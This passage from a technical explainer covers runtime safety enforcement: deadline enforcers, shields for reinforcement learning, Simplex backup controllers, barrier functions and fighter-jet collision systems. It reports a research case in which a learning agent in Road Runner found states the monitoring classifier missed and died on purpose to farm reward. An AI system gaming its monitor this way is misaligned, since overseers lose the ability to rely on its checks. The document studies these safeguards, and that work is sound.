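where ◇[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds" and x says which A and B belong together. If the enforcer can cause B, it can let A happen and wait. If it can only suppress A, it has to stop A from happening at all unless B comes at once, because after A it would have no means of ensuring that B follows.

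The deadline has to be finite. If the rule said only that B must happen eventually, an enforcer could put off causing B forever and never reach a moment when it had to act. The enforcer could set its own deadline, but then the designer might as well have written one into the rule.

With a finite deadline, the rule is formally a safety property, because once 30 seconds have passed without B, nothing can repair the run. Hublet, Lima and colleagues prove that in their model, every rule an enforcer can keep without altering valid runs is a safety property. Proactive enforcement is therefore still subject to the limit on modules that cannot delay actions, but it can enforce deadlines that blocking cannot.

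### One deadline, step by step

Let A(x) mean that someone presses the emergency button in lift x, and B(x) that the control room receives a call from lift x. The enforcer can place the call but can't stop anyone from pressing the button. Its clock ticks once a second. The table is based on Hublet and colleagues' example for EnfGuard, their 2025 enforcer. Someone presses the button in lift 1 at time 0, and the lift's own software fails to call the control room.

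| Time | What the system does | What is still owed | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reports A(1) | B(1) within 30 s | Records the obligation |
| 1 s | Nothing | B(1) within 29 s | Waits |
| 2–29 s | Nothing | B(1) within 28 s, falling to 1 s | Waits |
| 30 s | Nothing | B(1) now | Causes B(1) |
| 31–49 s | Nothing | Nothing | Waits |
| 50 s | Reports B(2) | Nothing | Lets it pass |

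At each tick the enforcer rewrites the obligation with a shorter deadline. When the time left reaches zero, the enforcer places the call itself, because that is the only remaining way to keep the rule. If the lift's software had called at 12 seconds, the enforcer would have deleted the obligation and not intervened. A call from lift 2 would not have counted, since x has to match.

The enforcer waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with a system that may still comply on its own. This leaves no time for a second attempt, so if the phone line is dead at 30 seconds, the rule is broken. Designers who worry about this can give the enforcer an earlier deadline than the real one, but it will then make some unnecessary calls.

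The guarantee also depends on speed. Let t be the time between two ticks, d₁ the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, d₂ the longest time a message takes in one direction, and d₃ the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. Hublet, Lima and colleagues require

t > d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃.

Suppose the lift's computer takes 200 milliseconds, each of the two messages 50, and the enforcer 100. The total is 400 milliseconds, so a one-second tick is long enough, but a third of a second is too short.

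Placing a call takes effect almost at once, but braking a car takes time, so a module for a car has to start braking well before the limit. It may also have to act between ticks, as the cruise-control module of Sarwar and colleagues does.

### How fast EnfGuard runs

EnfGuard accepts rules that count events, calculate averages or call other programs. One example rule requires an alert if a statistical test for outliers indicates that a data centre's servers have rebooted unusually often in the past half hour. Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 rules, including privacy requirements, rules for a large distributed computing platform and fraud checks. They used both real and synthetic event logs.

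They replayed each log at increasing speeds and noted the highest speed at which even the slowest response came before the next tick. On an ordinary desktop processor, EnfGuard kept up with the logs' real speed for all but one of the rules. It handled between 20 and 200 events a second for rules that needed a lot of calculation or frequent intervention, and from 1,000 to 14,000 for simpler ones. The longest delay was under 20 milliseconds for most rules and above 100 milliseconds for four.

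These speeds are fast enough for office software. The real log used with the privacy rules contains 5,631 events from one year, and EnfGuard could enforce the deletion rule at more than 3,000 events a second. But the rules that require the most intervention are among the slowest to enforce, and the measured delays cover only the enforcer's own part, d₃ in the condition above. The longest delay in the tests, 392 milliseconds, would not matter for a deletion due within a month, but a car at motorway speed travels more than ten metres in that time.

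### A deletion request

Privacy law contains both kinds of rule. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) formalizes two requirements adapted from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The first allows a system to process personal data for a given purpose only if the user has consented to that purpose and has not withdrawn consent. Blocking is enough to enforce this requirement, because the enforcer can suppress any use of the data that lacks consent.

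The second requirement is that the system delete a user's data within 30 days of the user's request. Blocking cannot achieve this, because refusing the request would defeat its purpose and suppressing every later use of the data would still leave them in the database. The enforcer itself must be able to delete the data. In an example from Hublet, Lima and colleagues, a user makes the request on day 10, the system does nothing, and the enforcer orders the deletion on day 40.

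An enforcer can suppress or cause events only if programmers build the system to allow it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) explains that to make data use suppressable, the system must ask the enforcer for permission before it processes any data, and to make deletion causable, it must give the enforcer a command that erases particular items.

They also show that a rule that seems to require action may be enforceable by blocking alone. Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the user gave it. The enforcer can keep the company within this rule, without producing any proof itself, by blocking the processing whenever the system can't demonstrate consent, because the duty applies only to processing that takes place.

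An enforcer should not be able to cause every kind of event. Logically, it could also satisfy the consent rule by recording a consent whenever the system uses someone's data. Every use would then have a matching consent in the log, even though the user had agreed to nothing. Basin, Hublet and colleagues therefore insist that the enforcer should only be able to suppress the processing, never to cause a consent event. An enforcer that deduces its actions from the rule can select any action that satisfies the formula, so its designers have to decide beforehand which actions it may take.

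## Shields for robots and the importance of the default action

An enforcer for office software needs a rule and a clock. A safety module for a robot also needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, because a command that breaks no rule now may make a collision two seconds later unavoidable. A *shield* is a module that engineers compute from a safety rule and such a model.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced the method for hardware circuits. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be too complicated to verify, but a small shield on its output can enforce three rules:

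- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

Like the enforcers for other programs that must respond in every cycle, the shield corrects a wrong output at once.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without a shield, the program will also try harmful actions as it learns.

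### From a rule to a winning region

Alshiekh and colleagues work through an example with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The policy opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The safety rule requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that each valve setting last at least three seconds to limit wear.

The shield also needs a model of the tank, but a coarse one is enough. This model leaves out energy use and includes only the limits on the flow. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.

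Engineers combine the rule and the model into a game between the system and its environment. The system chooses the valve setting, and the environment, treated as an opponent, can choose any flow within the limits. The system wins if it never breaks the rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe how a computer finds this region by working backwards, much as Reniers and Cai do for supervisors. The computer first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which the environment can force a move to a marked state whatever the system does, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region.

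In symbols, let F be the set of states that obey the rule, A the set of actions, and next(x, a, e) the state that follows x when the system does a and the environment does e. The winning region W is the largest set for which

W = {x ∈ F : ∃a ∈ A, ∀e: next(x, a, e) ∈ W}.

The tank's game has 602 states, most of them in the winning region. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would break no rule immediately, but the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in while nobody drew any water. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres could run out.

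### A menu of actions or a replacement

Alshiekh and colleagues connect a shield to a policy in two ways. A *menu shield*, which they call preemptive, acts before the policy decides. It lists all the safe actions, and the policy picks one. The list is the set S(x) from the ideal filter of Hsu and colleagues, which engineers can compute once they know the winning region:

S(x) = {a ∈ A : ∀e: next(x, a, e) ∈ W}.

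A *replacement shield*, or post-posed shield, acts after the policy has decided, as that ideal filter does.

A menu of safe actions leaves the choice among them to the policy, which has learned what earns reward. But a menu requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and only some do. A replacement shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training.

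When a shield blocks an action, someone has to choose the replacement. The basic design of Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each situation. In another version they describe, the policy ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a programming library that lets the user choose a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the least risky action, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. Doing nothing preserves the guarantee only if it is safe wherever the shield might intervene.

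A menu shield resembles a veto-only layer because it only removes options. But its guarantee depends on the policy choosing an action from the menu at every step. This is no problem in most simulators, because the simulated world waits for the next action. A real robot keeps moving while its computer is busy or has crashed. Whatever the robot does during that time is the default action, which may not be one the shield allows.

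### Comparing the safe sets

We can calculate exactly how much a module gains from having its own actions. Suppose designers can assume nothing about the policy, which may propose the worst possible action at every step, or no action. Let d be the default action.

With a veto-only layer, either the proposal or d takes effect. If the policy proposes nothing, or only things that the layer has to block, d takes effect step after step. The layer can therefore guarantee safety only within a set V of harmless states that the default action never leaves:

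x ∈ V ⇒ ∀e: next(x, d, e) ∈ V.

The layer can always keep the system inside such a set by blocking every proposal that might lead out of it. The layer's safe set is the largest such V. It contains the states from which the system would stay out of harm if it never received another command.

In each state, a module with its own actions needs only one action that keeps the system inside, and that action may differ between states. This condition defines W. If doing nothing is one of the module's options, every state in V meets the condition with a = d, so V ⊆ W. The module's safe set is therefore at least as large as the veto-only layer's. Giving the module more actions can enlarge W but cannot shrink it.

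The two sets can be very different. Suppose the water tank's default action is to leave the valve as it is. A closed valve may let the tank run dry, and an open one may let it overflow, so V is empty although W contains most of the states. For the traffic light, the sets can be equal. If both roads get red whenever the shield blocks an output, none of the three rules can be broken. A shield that can also choose other colours adds no safety, though it keeps more traffic moving.

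Even a veto-only layer could keep the system safe throughout W if the policy always proposed a safe action after a block. In states that are in W but not in V, the designers of a veto-only layer are relying on the policy to do this.

A car heading for a wall shows what the difference means in metres. The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

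If the brakes respond half a second late, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 43.3 metres in total to stop. Suppose the wall is 50 metres away and the policy proposes to accelerate. The module correctly blocks the proposal. The table shows what happens next if the policy proposes nothing better.

| What the car does after the block | Distance needed to stop | Result with the wall 50 m away |
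|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier command to accelerate at 2 m/s² | It never stops | Hits the wall at 24.5 m/s after 2.2 s |
| Coasts without losing speed | It never stops | Hits the wall at 20 m/s after 2.5 s |
| Coasts, with drag slowing it by 1 m/s² | 200 m | Hits the wall at 17.3 m/s after 2.7 s |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s | 43.3 m | Stops 6.7 m short |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² at once | 33.3 m | Stops 16.7 m short |

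If the default is coasting, blocking "accelerate" only makes the crash slightly slower. To prevent the crash, the block would have had to come much earlier. With drag of 1 m/s², a veto-only layer would have to keep 200 metres clear ahead of a car at this speed. Without drag, the only safe state is standing still, so the layer would have to block the first command to move. A larger safe set therefore also gives the policy more freedom. A module that can brake without delay could let the car drive on for another 16.7 metres before having to intervene.

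The table lists braking but not which component commands it. If the car brakes whenever it receives no valid command, braking is the default action, and a veto-only layer is enough to stop the car in time. Railway air brakes work this way, coming on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops. Designers can therefore either make braking the default action or give the module control of the brakes, as in the backup controllers of the next section.

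### Shielding during training and afterwards

A shield that overrides a learning program also affects what the program learns. If the program proposes one action and the shield carries out another, it is unclear which action should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues tried both punishing the program for the unsafe proposal and giving the proposal whatever reward the replacement earned. With either method, the program may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

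In the experiments, shielding did not make learning worse and often made it faster. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a video game about a submarine, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.

The point at which a shield is added affects how well the policy performs. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested this with a simulated cruise control that had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. A policy trained with a menu shield had an average cost of 6,912, where lower is better. A policy trained without a shield and given a replacement shield afterwards had a cost of 11,371, because it had learned a way of driving that the shield kept interrupting. Choosing the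 replacements to minimise cost recovered only about 5% and led to 29% more interventions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the shield is removed. It uses six simulated tasks in which the program observes only part of its surroundings, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a faster robot. The table gives the average number of safety violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 attempts, with at most one violation per attempt.

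| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

A program under a permanent shield has little reason to learn what is dangerous, and this became clear when the shield was suddenly switched off. When the shield was instead phased out by applying it with decreasing probability, the program experienced the consequences of its mistakes a few at a time. It still committed some violations, so a good record under a shield is weak evidence that the program would be safe without one.

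A shield also does not make a program good at its task. In the task with the faster robot, a program that chose at random among the permitted actions reached the exit only 8% of the time.

In many environments, a shield can't guarantee safety because sensors fail and floors are slippery, but it can allow only actions that carry a small risk. For each action in each state, TempestPy calculates the lowest probability of harm that the system can achieve after taking it, and permits the action if this probability is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer tested it in a small grid world where a program crosses slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the program earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually learned the route but kept falling in throughout training. TempestPy has to list every state of the model, which limits it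 to small environments.

### A person in place of the shield

Computing a shield requires a model. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) avoided this requirement in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program learn Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

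They chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe was the paddle going too near the bottom of the screen, which the player can prevent by moving up. Losing a point didn't count, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In shield terms, the winning region extended almost to the harm itself, so nobody had to plan ahead.

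The Blocker's response to a catastrophic action differed between games. In Pong, it substituted "up". In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers, it kept the program's movement and removed the shot. No catastrophes occurred in either game. In Road Runner, where a bird has to escape from a coyote, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. The Blocker only rejected actions in this game, and the program had to choose again. It always left the action that looked least dangerous available. Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop.

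The evidence suggests that Road Runner went worse because of the monitor, not because the Blocker had no replacement action. By dying at the right moment, the program could repeat the first level and collect more points there than on the second, so training rewarded any way of dying that the classifier failed to recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, the program learned after 16 million frames to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the screen looked unlike the usual training images. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They did not try both kinds of response in the same game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the response from that of the monitor.

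Even after mastering Pong, the program still attempted the catastrophe about once in a hundred games. Human labelling time was also a problem. Saunders and colleagues estimated that if the program had rarely attempted the catastrophe from the start, collecting enough examples would have taken 110 days of labelling instead of four hours.

### Wrong models

A shield's guarantee depends on its model being correct. Suppose the car's shield is designed for braking at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The shield starts braking 33.3 metres from the wall, but the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 14 m/s.

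Carr and colleagues prove that if a shield only has to avoid bad states, its model must include every possible state change, but the probabilities don't have to be correct. Leaving out a possible change can break the safety guarantee. Including changes that never happen makes the shield stricter than necessary, but it is still safe.

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system only has to be correct in environments that fit the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game therefore counts as won from then on. The shield then permits every action, even though the situation has just proved less predictable than its designers assumed.

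The way a shield is calculated can also leave gaps in it. Brorholt and colleagues computed shields by dividing the possible states into small regions and simulating a few starting points in each. In one of their tests, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. One of the shields computed with two starting points per dimension let the ball stop, but with four they found no failures in a million runs. Computing a shield with four points per dimension took 19 minutes, while a method that provides a proof took 41 hours at the same resolution.

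*Adaptive shields* update the model from new data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because some of the data must come from actions that the shield does not yet allow.

### Late observations

A shield with a correct model can still choose an unsafe action if its information is old. A pedestrian may have moved since the camera took its picture, so the shield has to choose an action that is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached by now.

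Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields of this kind for a driving simulator. In each half-second step of their model, the car can accelerate, brake or coast. They tested delays of up to three steps. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield braked for pedestrians and for other cars at a crossing. The shield prevented collisions in all the crossings they tested.

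The drawback is that the shield interferes more often. In a separate grid game, a robot collects treasure while a child chases it, and the shield has to prevent them from colliding. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122 in 2,000 steps, and the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8.

In the car simulations, the shield also switched on and off several times during one approach. It took control to guard against the worst the other car could do, released control when that did not happen, and then had to step in again. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that, even without delays, a replacement shield that waits until the last moment can make a system oscillate along the edge of its safe set and become unstable.

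### Outside the winning region

A shield can keep a system inside the winning region, but it can't guarantee that a system outside the region will get back in. A system may start outside, or end up there because the model was wrong. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used a deliberately pessimistic model of a car, with stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulator's. Even so, rounding positions and speeds to a grid occasionally put the car in a state for which the shield had no safe action, although this led to no violations in their tests.

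For such states, Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible. TempestPy's menu shield offers the actions with the lowest risk, even if that risk exceeds the threshold. This works well when the actions carry different risks, but it fails when harm is certain whatever the system does, because every action then has a 100% risk and the shield permits them all.

The choice may still matter a lot. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the wall is 30 metres away, no action within the car's lane can prevent a collision. Braking reduces the speed of impact to 6.3 m/s, while coasting leaves it at 20 m/s. A shield that counts every collision as equally bad can't distinguish between these outcomes. Its designers would have to specify how bad each one is, for instance by setting a separate limit on the risk of a collision above 10 m/s.

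## Backup controllers that take over

Computing a winning region requires working through every state the system could be in, and each extra variable multiplies the work. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the exact method at about six continuous variables, such as positions and speeds, which is too few for most aircraft. Engineers can avoid the computation by choosing one trusted manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and leaving the policy unrestricted as long as that manoeuvre would still work.

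The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an unverified main controller (the policy), a simpler, verified *backup controller* (the module's fallback policy), and a rule that determines which of them is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one form of *run time assurance*, the aerospace term for a module that monitors a system in operation and changes unsafe commands.

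The proof of safety doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the policy can be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof. But the design adds parts that can fail and gives attackers a larger target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job, since engineers could then verify that controller and use it alone.

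### One decision cycle

Take the car from the previous section, which is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 metres away and can brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the module makes a decision ten times a second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The module reads the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later if it accepted the proposal.
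3. It calculates whether the backup, which is full braking, could still stop the car from there.
4. If so, it passes the proposal. Otherwise it discards the proposal and brakes.

| Time | Speed | Distance to the wall | Distance left after one more step | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 50.0 m | 48.0 m | 34.0 m | Accelerate |
| 0.4 s | 20.8 m/s | 41.8 m | 39.8 m | 36.8 m | Accelerate |
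| 0.5 s | 21.0 m/s | 39.8 m | 37.6 m | 37.5 m | Accelerate |
| 0.6 s | 21.2 m/s | 37.6 m | 35.5 m | 38.2 m | Brake |

If the brakes respond at once, the car stops 19 centimetres from the wall. If the module had switched one cycle later, the car would have hit the wall at 5.6 m/s.

When the backup takes over, the car is still almost 38 metres from the wall and has broken no rule. A monitor that only detected collisions would not trigger for another 1.6 seconds, when the car reached the wall. The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed, which may be long before a passenger would notice anything wrong. Real designs also switch a little earlier than the calculation requires, because a margin of 19 centimetres is too small for a wet road.

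### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hsu and colleagues show that safety filters as different as Simplex and the ideal filter have the same three parts: a monitor, a fallback policy, and an *intervention rule* that determines what takes effect when the monitor rejects a proposal. Let b(x) be the action that the fallback policy chooses in state x. In the notation of the previous section, the fallback can keep the system out of harm from every state in B, the largest set for which

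B = {x ∈ F : ∀e: next(x, b(x), e) ∈ B}.

The winning region W is defined the same way, except that the module may choose any action in each state. B therefore lies inside W, and a better fallback policy makes B larger. If the fallback is the default action, B is the safe set of a veto-only layer.

The monitor accepts a proposal u only if next(x, u, e) is in B for every e. Simplex carries out u if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise carries out the fallback's action, b(x). A system that starts in B therefore never leaves it, whatever the policy proposes, because the monitor has checked that any accepted proposal leads to a state in B, and the fallback's action does so by the definition of B. The guarantee comes from keeping the fallback available, even if it never has to run.

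The same argument works for a robot exploring a building without a map. The monitor accepts a movement only if the robot could then brake to a stop within space its sensors have already found to be free. As long as nothing in the building moves, the robot doesn't need to know what is around the next corner.

A filter that requires a guaranteed way out can also make a machine too cautious. Hsu and colleagues describe early self-driving cars that could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy motorway and took the exit ramp instead.

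### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either leaves a command alone or replaces it completely. A car that always intervenes with full braking is unpleasant to ride in and wears out its brakes. A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections that begin earlier. The function, h, measures how much room the system has left, and the filter permits only actions that use up this room slowly enough:

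ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state, here the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
- u is the action, here the car's acceleration.
- h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes if the system takes action u.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which sets how fast the margin may shrink.

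When the margin is large, the inequality allows it to shrink quickly. When the margin reaches zero, the inequality doesn't allow it to shrink at all, so the system can't leave the safe set. Among the permitted actions, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all u that satisfy the inequality,

where u₀ is the proposal.

For the car, let h be the number of metres that would remain if it braked fully now. With speed v and distance d from the wall, h = d − v²/12. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/6), where a is the acceleration. If α(h) is h metres per second, the inequality becomes

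a ≤ 6(h/v − 1).

The table compares the two kinds of intervention for a car at 20 m/s whose policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Margin h | Simplex carries out | The barrier filter carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hold the speed |
| 10 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Brake at 3 m/s² |
| 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |

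α determines how early the filter intervenes. With the α in the table, the filter starts to hold the car back when the margin falls below about 27 metres. Doubling α lowers this threshold to about 13 metres, and the car then has to brake more sharply.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that depends on such filters. Outside users run their own code on its swarm of small robots over the internet, and the staff could not check every program for collisions. Instead, the filter corrects the robots' movements as they happen, keeping them as close as possible to what the user's code commands.

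Finding h is difficult. If h were just the distance to the wall, its rate of change at any instant would be −v regardless of the acceleration, so the filter could not use the inequality to choose an acceleration. The function must also account for the limits of the brakes, or in some states no available action will satisfy the inequality. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing h work only for restricted kinds of system and do not work well for complicated robots. Even with a good h, something unforeseen may push the system out of the safe set, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no permitted action.

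### Giving control back

After a takeover, the module needs a rule for when the policy may resume control. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the monitor would accept the policy's proposals again. If the policy still tends towards the dangerous state, control then switches rapidly back and forth between the module and the policy, much as it did between the shield and the policy in the driving simulator.

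A *latched* module keeps the policy from regaining control too soon by leaving the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met. The condition might be a fixed time, a particular state, or a human operator's decision that the problem is over. Alternatively, the module can use two thresholds, so that the system must be well clear of danger before the policy regains control.

Some backup controllers never need to hand control back, because they can complete the mission themselves. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, distinguish *recovery* systems, which deal with a specific danger, from *reversionary* systems, which switch to a simpler controller that can complete the mission. A satellite's recovery system might turn the solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground.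 This protects the satellite but interrupts its work, whereas a reversionary controller would continue the work, perhaps less efficiently.

Returning control also makes the safety proof longer. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish what engineers have to show for small unmanned aircraft. If the backup keeps control for good, three conditions are enough:

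- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor allows the policy to fly or the backup is able to take over.
- While the policy flies, the aircraft stays safe between one check and the next, and whenever a check fails, the backup is able to take over.
- From any state in which the backup may take over, it keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies.

If the backup can return control to the policy, engineers must also show that the monitor would allow the policy to fly at that moment. The policy could still fail the next check, so control could switch back and forth between the two. In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft and returns to its policy only when the other aircraft is a set distance behind it, so the same encounter can't trigger the backup twice.

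### Checking the backup at run time

Proving in advance that a backup works from a large set of states can be as hard as computing a winning region. Engineers can instead prove only that the system can safely remain in a few states, and check the rest by simulation while the system operates. For example, a car can stand still away from traffic, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

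In each cycle, the module simulates one step of the policy's proposal followed by the whole backup manoeuvre. It accepts the proposal only if the simulated path avoids harm and ends in one of the safe resting states. It also stores the path so that it can follow it if the check fails in the next cycle.

This lets engineers use an unverified backup, such as a neural network. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain, the backup only has to suggest escape routes, which the module checks before relying on them. If the network suggests a bad route, the module rejects it and uses the last good one, so a poor backup makes the system more restrictive but not unsafe.

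The guarantee now depends on the simulation. Errors in the model grow with the length of the simulated path, and a program that checks the path at separate points may miss a collision between them. If engineers can bound wind or other disturbances, the module can simulate every path those bounds allow, but this requires more computing and makes the module intervene earlier.

Judging safety by whether the backup would work can also cause unnecessary takeovers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated motorway. The car's own lane is clear, so driving straight on would be safe. Another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre is to change to an empty lane beyond it. Two of the three filters compared changed lanes anyway, to ensure that the lane change could be completed.

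*Model predictive shielding* tests whether the backup would work after a single step of the policy. *Backup CBF* uses the backup to construct a barrier function. *Gatekeeper* looks for any later moment at which the backup would work, and lets the policy continue until then if the path is safe. The table gives the share of time each filter left the policy's commands unchanged, averaged over five runs. In the hallway task, a robot has to reach a goal while a faster obstacle that fills the corridor repeatedly sweeps through. The robot's backup is to hide in a side pocket.

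| Filter | Motorway | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 60.8% | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% | Yes |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never got past it. With gatekeeper, it retreated once and then went on to the goal. But gatekeeper has to predict what the policy will do for several seconds, up to ten in the hallway, while model predictive shielding needs only the next step. Predicting that far ahead is easy for the simple controllers in these simulations, but no module can simulate a human pilot's next ten seconds in the same way.

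### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16 fighter has a backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. It entered service in the autumn of 2014. The system continually simulates a recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path, with a buffer added, touches the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

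In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A veto-only layer could not have saved him, because blocking an unconscious pilot's commands would have left the aircraft in its dive.

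The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third, an order that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues admit may seem counter-intuitive. To do no harm, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. To avoid interfering, the system must not activate during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

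This order helped persuade pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery could start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers count a recovery as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

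The late start protects the pilot's freedom but leaves little time to correct an error. It works partly because the manoeuvre is always the same and resembles what pilots learn in training, so engineers can test it thoroughly and pilots know what to expect. Test pilots also trusted the system more once they knew its reliability was 98%.

### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2024 flight tests of Guardrails, a module that takes control gradually, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force while Guardrails acted to keep the aircraft within them.

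Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as its barrier function h. To apply the usual inequality, it would have to calculate how this margin responds to small changes in each of the eight variables in its aircraft model, which takes a lot of computing. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

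When the aircraft is far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies as usual. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is one, so the backup has full control. The constant β sets how near the edge the aircraft must be before the pilot notices the backup.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then descend below the lower one, but the aircraft crossed neither. In another, the pilot flew straight at a *geofence*, a virtual boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly along the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. When a pilot turned away from a limit, they quickly regained control.

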